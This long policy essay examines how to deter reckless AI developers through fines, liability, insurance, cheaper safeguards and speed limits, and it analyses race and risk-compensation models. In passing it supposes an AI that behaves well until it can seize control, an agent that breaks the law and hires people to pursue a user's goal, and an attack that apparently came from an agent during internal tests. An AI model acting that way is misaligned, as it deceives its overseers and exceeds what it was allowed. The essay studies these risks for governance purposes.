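Let *G* be what a company gains by breaking a rule, *F* the fine, and *q* the chance that regulators catch the company and make it pay. A company that cares only about money will obey the rule if

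*q* × *F* > *G*

If the company is certain to pay, the fine only has to exceed the gain. If it has a one-in-four chance of paying, the fine has to be more than four times the gain.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, falls far short of this for the largest companies. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. The maximum fine for a first violation equals about eight minutes of that revenue.

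To estimate the gain from breaking a rule, as opposed to total revenue, suppose that skipping a test gets a new model out a week early and that the model raises the company's revenue by 5% that week. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the gain is about $65 million. If the company has an even chance of paying a fine, the fine would have to exceed $130 million for breaking the rule to be unprofitable on average. New York would have to prove more than 40 separate violations to reach that amount.

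Both New York and California considered larger fines. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximum fines by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A California State Assembly analysis lists the same cut, from $10 million to $1 million, among the changes to SB 53, that state's law. The original amounts would not have deterred Anthropic in this example either, since its revenue reaches $10 million in less than an hour and a half.

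The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic had four quarters like its third quarter, its maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Even a one-in-30 chance of paying that much would outweigh a $65 million gain. But the fine is based on the previous year's turnover, so it is less of a threat to a fast-growing company.

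The size of the penalty hardly mattered to Scholz's factory managers, but they already wanted to avoid accidents. Reckless developers have noticed the risk and decided it is worth taking, so the size of the penalty should matter more to them.

### What a law with small fines can still do

The publicity from a small fine can cost a company more than the fine itself. If a state attorney general showed that a company had lied about its safety testing, the company could lose customers and staff worth far more than $1 million, especially if it had advertised itself as careful.

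Courts may issue injunctions as well as fines under the RAISE Act, according to *New York's RAISE Act* (2026), an analysis the law firm Burgher Gray wrote two months before the governor signed the final text. A judge can impose much heavier penalties on a company that ignores an injunction.

Reporting duties also produce dated records of what a company knew, which were hard to obtain after the attack on Hugging Face. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, California protects staff who assess or manage critical safety incidents from retaliation if they report substantial dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal regulators. A court could later use such reports as evidence that a company had consciously disregarded a risk.

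### State and EU rules compared

California, New York and Illinois have laws on frontier AI, and the EU has rules for general-purpose AI models.

| Law | Main duties | Whom it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Developers whose models all took 10²⁶ or fewer computing operations to train; those with annual revenue of $500 million or less escape the framework duty |
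| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if people are in imminent danger; file statements with a new state office | Models not developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at its accredited universities; developers with revenue of $500 million or less escape the framework duty |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties to the other two states, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Smaller developers, which escape the audits |
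| The EU's AI Act, whose general-purpose rules began to apply in August 2025 | Document every model; for the most capable, also test for and reduce risks to society, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity | Models not offered in the EU; military uses; most research and testing before a model goes on the market |

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits, according to another Morrison Foerster analysis, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York is distinctive for its new office, which can make its own rules, so the state could tighten some requirements without passing another law (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

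The revenue threshold leaves a gap because a company can be dangerous before it sells much. A start-up with billions of dollars of investment and no product would fall below the $500 million threshold. In California it would still have to report incidents if it had trained a frontier model, but the fines in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* apply only to large developers. The computing threshold also leaves a gap, because a developer with better methods could build an equally capable model with fewer operations. These gaps could matter a great deal if one careless or reckless company can account for most of the risk.

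California and New York fine large developers for the same four things, which don't include releasing a dangerous model: failing to publish or submit a required document, making a false or misleading statement, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow their own frameworks. According to BillTrack50's summary, an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act would have banned deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law's penalty clause has nothing similar. The states can therefore fine a company for breaking an ambitious promise in its framework but not for leaving that promise out, which gives a reckless developer a reason to write a vague framework.

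### Whether the developer's knowledge matters

California and New York can fine a developer without proving that it knew about a danger. California's definition of catastrophic risk, in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), covers a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. "Foreseeable" is closer to the *Model Penal Code*'s test for negligence than to its test for recklessness. California does, however, exempt false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

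The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models only if they broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine is the same for careless and reckless developers.

This makes the laws easier to enforce. A regulator that wants to fine a company for a missing incident report does not have to find out which employee read which alert in June. But a company that deliberately hides an incident faces the same $1 million maximum as one that loses the paperwork. Both states base the fine on the severity of the violation, but even the worst first violation costs New York's largest developers very little.

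### The federal bills

Congress has three serious bills on frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. This is a change from September, when a Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would have done so.

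| Bill | Who tests the models | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | It sets no binding federal safety standards. |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model. |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the regulator can limit how fast capabilities grow. |

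The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would do the most about racing. It would let the government's AI testing centre, CAISI, limit the growth of a company's capabilities or the resources it puts into frontier models. CAISI could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim thinks would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. This would cover accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during internal tests.

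The bill's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its measures would start after 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, most of its rules wouldn't apply to developers until mid-2028. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) includes civil penalties but doesn't specify an amount, so it is too early to apply the deterrence condition to them.

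The bills' chances may improve when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation Democrats pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

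### Amodei's five principles

Dario Amodei published his own outline for a federal law on 30 November. As Stanton reports, he wants it to have five parts:

1. **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block a release, internal use or even training.
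3. **Embedded evaluators.** Outside evaluators would have roughly the same access as employees to a company's safety practices.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** Companies could not let AI improve itself without human involvement. One method would be a waiting period before a much more capable model could help build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

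The first three would let regulators see what a company was doing and stop it. The last two deal more directly with the race, because they would slow every company covered by the law. Amodei argues that even if most companies behave safely, a single company that doesn't can endanger the public. An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so he would combine it with export controls and better security.

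### The objection that Anthropic is writing its own rules

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives' manifestos, objects to an earlier version of Amodei's plan. He argues that Amodei consistently asks for rules that help Anthropic, such as requiring other companies to adopt tests and audits it already uses. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because people earning a fifth as much as the engineers around them would eventually apply for jobs at the company. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed as a check on Enron, and says bank supervision works only because the government requires it and can impose large fines.

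The November outline addresses part of this, since Amodei now says nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. The SAFE AI Act addresses more of it by using government evaluators, although the government would also struggle to match the industry's salaries.

The critics have better evidence in a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers and that Politico published in October. The bill would have let outside evaluators certify themselves, with no licence or common standard, according to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026). Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

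The draft would also have made it hard to block a model. The Commerce Department would have had to persuade a federal court, which would have owed no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have had to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available. The draft would have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws as well. Hashim does credit the draft with good provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research.

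Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the company's draft bill in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft turned ideas the company had promoted for months into legal language, and left out newer ones, such as pacing, that the company did not yet know how to write as law. He also said Anthropic would revise the part that overrode state laws.

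Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further than a federal law in most areas. The criticism may have changed his mind, or Anthropic may ask for less in private than in public. The next legal text Anthropic supports will be better evidence of which explanation is right than another essay would be.

A rule can suit Anthropic and still make everyone safer. Amodei's first three principles would cost Anthropic less than a rival starting from nothing, but the public would gain from the rival's extra testing. The last two are harder to judge. A limit on progress would restrict the leading companies most, but it could also stop smaller competitors from catching up. Congress can reduce this problem by having an independent regulator set the limit and by checking that the limit binds the company that proposed it.

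### Why liability alone fails

Liability gives developers a reason to prevent ordinary accidents, because victims can sue for what they lost. It works much less well when the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion takes a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can pay at most $1 trillion, so its expected payment is at most $1 billion. Liability therefore gives it a reason to spend up to $1 billion on preventing the disaster, which is 1% of what prevention would be worth to the world.

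If the catastrophe kills everyone, or leaves AI systems in control, no court will be left to order payment. In the 2016 race model, every team already gets nothing after a disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit would not change any team's choice.

Amodei similarly says, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, that companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they complied with AI regulation. But he thinks regulation is needed as well as liability, and Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough.

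Lawmakers are also debating whether to strengthen liability for smaller harms. In the United States, Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The EU left gaps when it withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*), and the centrist parties in the European Parliament disagree about bringing such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

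Some people want developers to face less liability. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II* argues that the United States has usually protected the providers of basic technologies, such as railways and electricity, from lawsuits over what other people do with them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from lawsuits over customers' misuse if they earn a certificate from a government-approved private body. This could be a good trade for catastrophic risks, where the threat of a lawsuit is weak anyway. But if developers can choose between certifiers, the certifiers have a reason to be lenient, as Bullock said of the auditors in Anthropic's draft.

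### Compulsory insurance

A law could make developers buy insurance before they train or release a dangerous model. The insurer would charge a reckless company more, or refuse to cover it, so the company would pay for the risk before anything went wrong. In *Selected Essays*, Tian considers a precedent from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the liability of US nuclear operators at about $560 million and created an industry-wide insurance pool, with the government covering damage beyond the pool. If one company's accident raised everyone's premiums, its competitors would have a reason to watch it.

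Insurers set prices using past losses, and there are none from an AI catastrophe. An insurer that underestimated the risk would charge reckless developers too little. A $560 million cap on liability would also protect developers from the losses that matter most, since they would owe only a tiny fraction of $100 trillion in damage. No insurer could pay for a global catastrophe, so insurers would have little more reason than developers to price the risk correctly.

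### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes making developers pay for catastrophes they risked but did not cause. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that when an AI system causes a harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond the victim's loss, even if nobody was malicious or reckless.

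Suppose releasing a model creates a one-in-100,000 chance of a $100 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion, and a one-in-ten chance of a $5 million accident that reveals the same danger. The developer has only a one-in-ten chance of paying damages for the accident, so a court would have to add $10 billion to those damages to make the developer pay for the larger risk. Under this approach, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI for its own losses from the July attack and for the risk that similar agents might have done much worse.

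A court would have to estimate the chance of something that did not happen, and experts' estimates of AI catastrophe differ enormously. The US Supreme Court also said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. The award in this example is 2,000 times the compensation, so American courts probably could not make it without new legislation or a change in the case law.

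The method also depends on near misses happening and being discovered. If an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to take control, nobody would have a reason to sue beforehand. And a company facing $10 billion in damages for a $5 million accident would have a strong reason to hide the accident, which makes incident reports and whistleblower protection more important.

### Strict criminal liability

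In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) proposes strict liability offences for AI developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks. Prosecutors usually have to prove a defendant's state of mind, but for a strict liability offence they only have to prove what the defendant did. Krook imagines an AI agent that breaks the law while pursuing a lawful goal set by its user, and hires people online to do the physical work. Under existing law, perhaps nobody is guilty, because the workers may not know they are taking part in a crime, the user did not ask for one, and the law does not treat the AI as having a mind.

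Strict liability would also stop a developer from escaping punishment because its knowledge was scattered among several teams. But it would punish both a developer that nobody could have warned and one that ignored warnings from its own staff. Punishing the developer that nobody could have warned may encourage general caution, though it cannot make that developer look for a danger no one has thought of. Many people would also think it unfair to convict someone of a serious crime without proof of fault.

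An offence that applies only after harm has the same weakness as a lawsuit, because a catastrophe may leave nobody to prosecute. Legislators could avoid this by making it a crime to run a dangerous model without specified safeguards, just as driving over the alcohol limit is a crime even if the driver hits nobody. They would have to specify the safeguards and update them as models improved.

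## Making safety cheaper, and when that raises the risk

Rules and penalties make it less attractive to ignore a danger. Another approach is to make the danger easier to avoid. AI researchers use the term "safety tax" for the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) credits the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

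Lowering the tax should help most with reckless developers, because they know about the danger but won't pay what it costs to avoid it. Suppose a safeguard would remove a one-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $1 trillion. The safeguard is worth $100 million to the world. A developer that would bear only 1% of the damage values it at $1 million, so it would refuse to pay $20 million for the safeguard but would pay $500,000. If researchers can bring the price down that far, the developer will install the safeguard without a new law. A careless developer might not install it even for free, because it sees no need for it.

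Making safety cheaper works only if cost decides how much safety a developer adopts. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes two situations in which it does. In one, a developer shares the public's concern but has to keep up with a competitor. In the other, the developer cares less but gives way to worried staff up to a certain cost, and the staff choose the measures that add the most safety within that limit. A cheaper technique increases safety in both cases. But a developer trying to satisfy regulators, the public or poorly informed employees will pick whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost, which may do little for safety. Such a developer may be more likely to adopt a safeguard that is easy to explain and verify than one that is merely cheap.

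### What safeguards cost

The best-measured example is Anthropic's misuse classifiers, programs that check conversations with its Claude models and block dangerous ones. They use computing power and annoy customers when they block harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports these drawbacks for an early version, and Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares them with those of its replacement.

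| | 2025 system | 2026 system |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing needed to run the model | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38 percentage points more than without the classifiers | 0.05% |

For a company that spends $1 billion a year on computing to run its models, the extra cost would fall from $237 million to about $10 million. The classifiers would wrongly refuse about one harmless request in 2,000, down from about one in 260. Anthropic says the new system also blocks misuse more reliably.

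Most of the saving comes from checking conversations in two stages. While Claude writes an answer, it produces internal numbers that it would normally discard. A simple program uses these numbers to check whether the conversation looks dangerous, which takes almost no extra computation. Only suspicious conversations go on to a classifier that needs more computation. The simple program can raise many false alarms because each one leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

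*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a 40-fold cut in compute relative to an intermediate design that used more compute than the 2025 system. Compared with the 2025 system, the cut is about 24-fold.

Preventing misuse also means losing customers, and better engineering does less to avoid that loss. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), Anthropic told investors that customers who broke its rules provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, that is roughly $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion a quarter. Enforcement would not lose Anthropic all of this, since some customers would presumably change their behaviour and stay. Even so, the lost revenue could make the computing bill a small part of the safety tax. Other safeguards mainly take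 time, as when Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks.

### How a safety advance can raise the risk

A developer may respond to a safer technology by using it more dangerously, which is called risk compensation. Suppose a developer works at a speed of 1, and each unit of speed carries a 2% chance of catastrophe. A safety advance then halves the danger to 1% per unit. If the developer's speed stays the same, the total risk falls to 1%. If the developer speeds up to 1.5, the risk is 1.5%, which is still lower than before. At a speed of 2 the risk is back to 2%, and at any higher speed the safety advance has made catastrophe more likely.

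Larger advances are harder to cancel out. If an advance removes 90% of the danger, the developer would have to go ten times as fast to bring the risk back to where it started.

It may seem irrational for a developer to take back more safety than it has gained. *Notes on risk compensation*, a forum post, explains why it can be rational, even for a developer with no rivals. In its model, the developer chooses how capable an AI to build, *C*. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), where *S* measures how much safety work people have done. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets *C* plus *k*, the value of life without the AI. A catastrophe is worth nothing, so the developer maximises

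(*C* + *k*) × e^(−*C*/*S*)

The best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or zero if *S* is smaller than *k*. The table shows what happens when *k* is 1.

| Safety work, *S* | Capability chosen, *C* | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |

When *S* is 1, the AI is so dangerous that the developer leaves it alone. Doubling the safety work raises the developer's expected payoff from 1 to about 1.2, so the developer takes the risk, and there is now a 39% chance of catastrophe.

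This changes once the developer can't usefully go any further. If *C* can't exceed 3, doubling the safety work again, from 4 to 8, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 31%. Aviation seems to have followed this pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. But once flying was common, there was little to gain from flying more recklessly, so further safety work made each flight much safer.

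The evidence from other fields is mixed. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that drivers had largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* says the evidence is especially strong for NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, while many studies in other areas have found little or no effect. NASCAR is a worrying comparison for AI because driving slightly faster can win the race.

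One commenter on the post objects that AI developers have little caution to give up because they aren't holding back much for safety. The post's author mostly agrees about the present but expects developers to hold back more as AI becomes more dangerous. Anthropic's six-week delay is an example of the caution that could be given up. A technique that sped up the company's security and alignment work could also let training start sooner.

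### Rivals who are holding back

Competition gives developers another reason to offset a safety gain by taking more risk. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. In the 2016 race model, each team chose its safety level once, but in this model a state can wait until it understands the technology better.

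There are three levels of knowledge, and in each round a state has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state can wait or use the most powerful version of the technology it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also use a weaker version, which is safer because the state understands it better. At the third level, the technology is completely safe. Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing is worth −*e*, where *e* is enmity as in the 2016 model, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states.

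In one example, enmity is 0.3, the leader is at the second level and the laggard is at the first. Both have a 25% chance of moving up in each round, and the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. Stafford and colleagues find that the states change their behaviour when the most powerful version's risk passes about 17%, and again when it passes about 20%. The overall risks below follow from these settings.

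| Disaster risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Overall chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both use the weaker version. | 3.7% |
| 18% | The leader uses the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both use the most powerful version. | 9.4% |
| 16% | Both use the most powerful version they can build. | 17.1% |

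A safety advance that cuts the risk of each use from 22% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more than four times as likely. Even if the advance cut the risk of the most powerful version to 5%, the same as the weaker one, the overall risk would be about 5%, which is still higher than at the start. But if both states were already using their most powerful versions at 16%, any further safety improvement would reduce the overall risk.

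When enmity is higher, states use the most powerful version even when it is very dangerous, so making it safer is more likely to help. When enmity is low, a small safety advance is more likely to backfire, because rivals start out more cautious and the advance can make them less so. Increasing enmity still never lowers the overall risk in the model, and often raises it.

Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large enough to cut the risk substantially, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states will choose it instead. But if somebody is already using the dangerous version, waiting prolongs the risk.

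The model has only three levels of knowledge and a fixed pace of research. It also assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous outcome when several are possible. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a related model, which Trager and Dafoe also helped create. In that model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety advance, but it makes the risk higher than before only under restrictive assumptions. Modeling Cooperation thinks that result is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". By default, it is therefore more reasonable to expect competition to cancel part of the benefit than to raise the overall risk.

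### Cheap computing and whom to subsidise

A government that wants safer AI might give developers cheap computing power, hoping they will spend some of it on safety. Jensen and colleagues model developers who buy computing and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance improves a developer's chance of winning the race, but it can also make the system harder to make safe:

performance = *B* × (computing spent on performance)^*β*

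safety = *A* × (computing spent on safety)^*α* × performance^(−*θ*)

Safety here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 9 means nine to one, or a 10% chance of disaster. *A* and *B* measure how productive the developer is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra computing improves results. *θ* is the safety tax. The higher it is, the more safety a developer loses as performance improves.

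Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5 and a developer doubles its computing for both purposes. If *θ* is 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall from 9 to about 6.4, and the chance of disaster rises from 10% to about 14%. If *θ* is 0.5, the odds rise to about 10.7 and the chance of disaster falls to about 8.5%. Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing for everyone makes identical developers safer only if *θ* is below *α*/*β*, which is 1 in this example, so cheap computing is most dangerous when the safety tax is high.

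Subsidising only the most careful developer can backfire. The subsidy puts pressure on its rival, which may cut corners to keep up, and the careful developer's extra safety may not make up for that. If the less careful developer gets the subsidy instead, it can feel a little less pressure to cut corners, and the careful one is less willing than its rival to sacrifice safety in response. When the two are fairly similar, subsidising the less careful one can therefore be safer.

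The answer changes when one developer is much more careful than the other, in the sense of believing that safety is hard to achieve. A rival that thinks safety is trivially easy will spend little on it, so if given cheap computing, it will mostly use it to improve performance. Helping the careful developer win is then the better option. But this result holds only if the winner alone can cause a disaster, because helping the careful developer win does not remove the danger from the losing rival's system.

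(The rival in this example underestimates how hard safety is, so it is closer to careless than reckless. When Jensen and colleagues define the careful developer as the one that considers a disaster more costly, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one.)

A very large subsidy to one developer avoids the problem, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes the chance of disaster arbitrarily small. This result assumes the winner has no other reason to want a more powerful system, and such a subsidy would mean a government choosing one company to dominate AI. Jensen and colleagues tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of parameter values, which does not prove that the claims always hold.

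### Why developers race

Knowing why developers are in a hurry helps predict how they will respond to cheaper safety. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable.

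Gan asks how much a month's delay would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept it. The answer is about 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole race. It has three parts:

- **Discounting** accounts for 0.25 points, because a company prefers to earn its money sooner.
- **Shared hazard** accounts for 0.5 points, because each company counts only part of the danger that its own speed creates for the industry.
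- **The contest** accounts for 7.5 points, because arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning the largest commercial prize.

If one rule set the same pace for all three, a month's delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the hazard by as little as 0.25 points, because nobody would gain or lose ground by waiting and the companies would count all of the danger. In Gan's main example, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The rule that is best for the companies as a group extends this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. It nearly halts capability research, letting companies spend only 0.06% of their computing on it. If the rule can delay them by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

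Gan then makes safety research 25% more productive. If the companies kept to the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by raising the share of computing they use for capabilities from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tests, racing faster cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

This is much milder than the reversal in the two-state model. Gan's companies are already racing hard when the safety advance arrives, whereas the two states are holding back. Risk compensation may therefore depend more on how much caution developers have left to give up than on how competitive they are.

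These percentages describe an invented scenario. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that the companies would spend half their computing on capabilities. The contest's importance also depends on the danger. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest accounts for about 44% of the difference between racing and following a common rule, compared with 65% in the main example. If that chance is below about 12%, even the strongest contest can't explain why companies would race so hard.

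Some experimental evidence also suggests that people in a race don't adjust much to danger. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players chose unsafe development about as often when their maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%.

### When free safety tools need a rule

Whether free safety tools will reduce the risk depends mainly on what currently limits the developer's speed.

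| Situation | Likely effect of a free safety tool |
|---|---|
| The developer is already going as fast as its chips, staff and customers allow. | The risk falls, because the developer can't speed up much. |
| The developer is holding back out of fear of a disaster, and the tool removes a small part of the danger. | The developer speeds up, and the risk could rise. |
| The developer is holding back, and the tool removes nearly all of the danger. | The risk probably falls, even if the developer speeds up a lot. |
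| The tool helps one developer get ahead, and a close rival hates losing. | The rival may cut corners, so the total risk could rise even if the first developer becomes safer. |

To find out which situation applies, an outsider can ask what a developer has delayed or cancelled for safety reasons, and what would make it resume. If a company says it will release a model as soon as its monitoring is good enough, a free monitoring tool will bring the release forward. If it has never delayed anything, the tool will probably improve safety without speeding up a release. Free tools are therefore safest to give to the least cautious developers, provided they use them.

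What the tool makes safer also matters. *Notes on risk compensation* recommends work that protects systems a developer was going to release anyway, over work that makes the developer comfortable releasing something much more powerful. Misuse classifiers for a current chatbot mostly protect a system that would be released anyway. A method that appears to make superintelligence controllable would encourage a more dangerous release, so the researchers developing it would need to be much more certain that it worked.

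When a developer is going slower than it could, free safety tools need to come with a rule that limits its speed or total risk. Requiring the developer to use the tools isn't enough, because it can use them and still speed up. In the earlier example, where an advance halved the danger of each unit of speed, a speed limit of 1.5 would guarantee that the total risk fell from 2% to 1.5% or less. In Gan's model, making every company devote 25% of its computing to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe to about 54% if they can still race, and to about 4% if a common rule also sets their pace.

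The White House Accord on Super Intelligence does not limit how fast companies develop AI. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026, committing to internal controls and outside audits. The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Gan argues that the audits could lower the risk by improving safety work, but that each company would still gain as much as before by going faster. A waiting period or a limit on capability growth, like those that Amodei and the SAFE AI Act propose, would address speed directly.

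A government could also reward developers for being safe. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues find that in several versions of their race model, rewarding developers who follow safety measures can speed up development while keeping developers' choices safe. Unlike cheap computing, such a reward goes only to developers who behave safely.

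### Careless and malicious actors

A lower price does little to influence careless developers, because they aren't looking for a safeguard. They can still benefit from one that is already switched on. If the software for running an open-weight model includes a misuse classifier by default, a developer who has never thought about weapons gets the protection without deciding anything. The classifier adds about 1% to the computing needed, so few would have a reason to turn it off.

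Defaults matter even at companies that know the danger well. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were missing from these chats over 11 months. Anthropic had invented the filters and knew what they were for. Their low price did not help because nobody had switched them on in that part of the company.

A malicious actor won't adopt even a free safeguard against the harm it wants to cause. If it runs an open-weight model on its own computers, it can remove the model's built-in safeguards. Some safety research could even help it, since a group planning an attack would also want an AI that reliably follows its orders.

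Policies that slow a race can have a similar drawback. In Gan's model, companies slow to the coordinated pace if they all publish their capability findings immediately, because none of them can get ahead. But the model includes only the danger that AI will escape its developers' control, not the harm a malicious reader could do with the findings.

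## Recognising those who want harm and denying them the means

Someone who wants a catastrophe will not install a safeguard against it, however little it costs. Other people can still threaten that person with something they fear, or keep the means out of their hands. Threats take less effort, because one credible threat can deter many people. But threats work only on people with something to lose, so it matters what a malicious actor is trying to achieve.

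### What malicious actors want

The condition for a fine to deter a company, *q* × *F* > *G*, also applies to an extortion gang if *q* is the chance of going to prison, *F* is the sentence and *G* is the money it extorts. The gang's members want to live to spend the money, so a higher chance of arrest makes the crime less attractive. For someone who expects to die in the attack, or hopes that everyone will, *F* is close to zero, so even certain capture would not deter them.

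| Aim | Example | Whether threats work |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Hackers who steal customer data and demand payment | Usually, if arrest is likely enough |
| An advantage for a state | Spies who break into another country's ministries | Often, if the victim can tell which state did it |
| Political or religious power | Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria | Perhaps on leaders who want to survive and rule, less on fighters prepared to die |
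| Mass death or human extinction | Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult | Hardly at all |

A government that can't tell whether a cyberattack came from a foreign intelligence service or a lone criminal will struggle to threaten either, and AI is making the two harder to tell apart. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that the sophistication of an attack no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because individuals can now run campaigns that used to take many skilled people.

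New technology can also weaken deterrence when everyone knows who the enemy is. During the Cold War, each superpower expected some of its nuclear submarines to survive a surprise attack, so neither could strike first without facing retaliation. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a technology that makes the submarines easy to track. Each side would then be safer striking first, and would know that the same was true of the other. The two states would need an agreement, or weapons that could survive an attack, because better threats would not help much.

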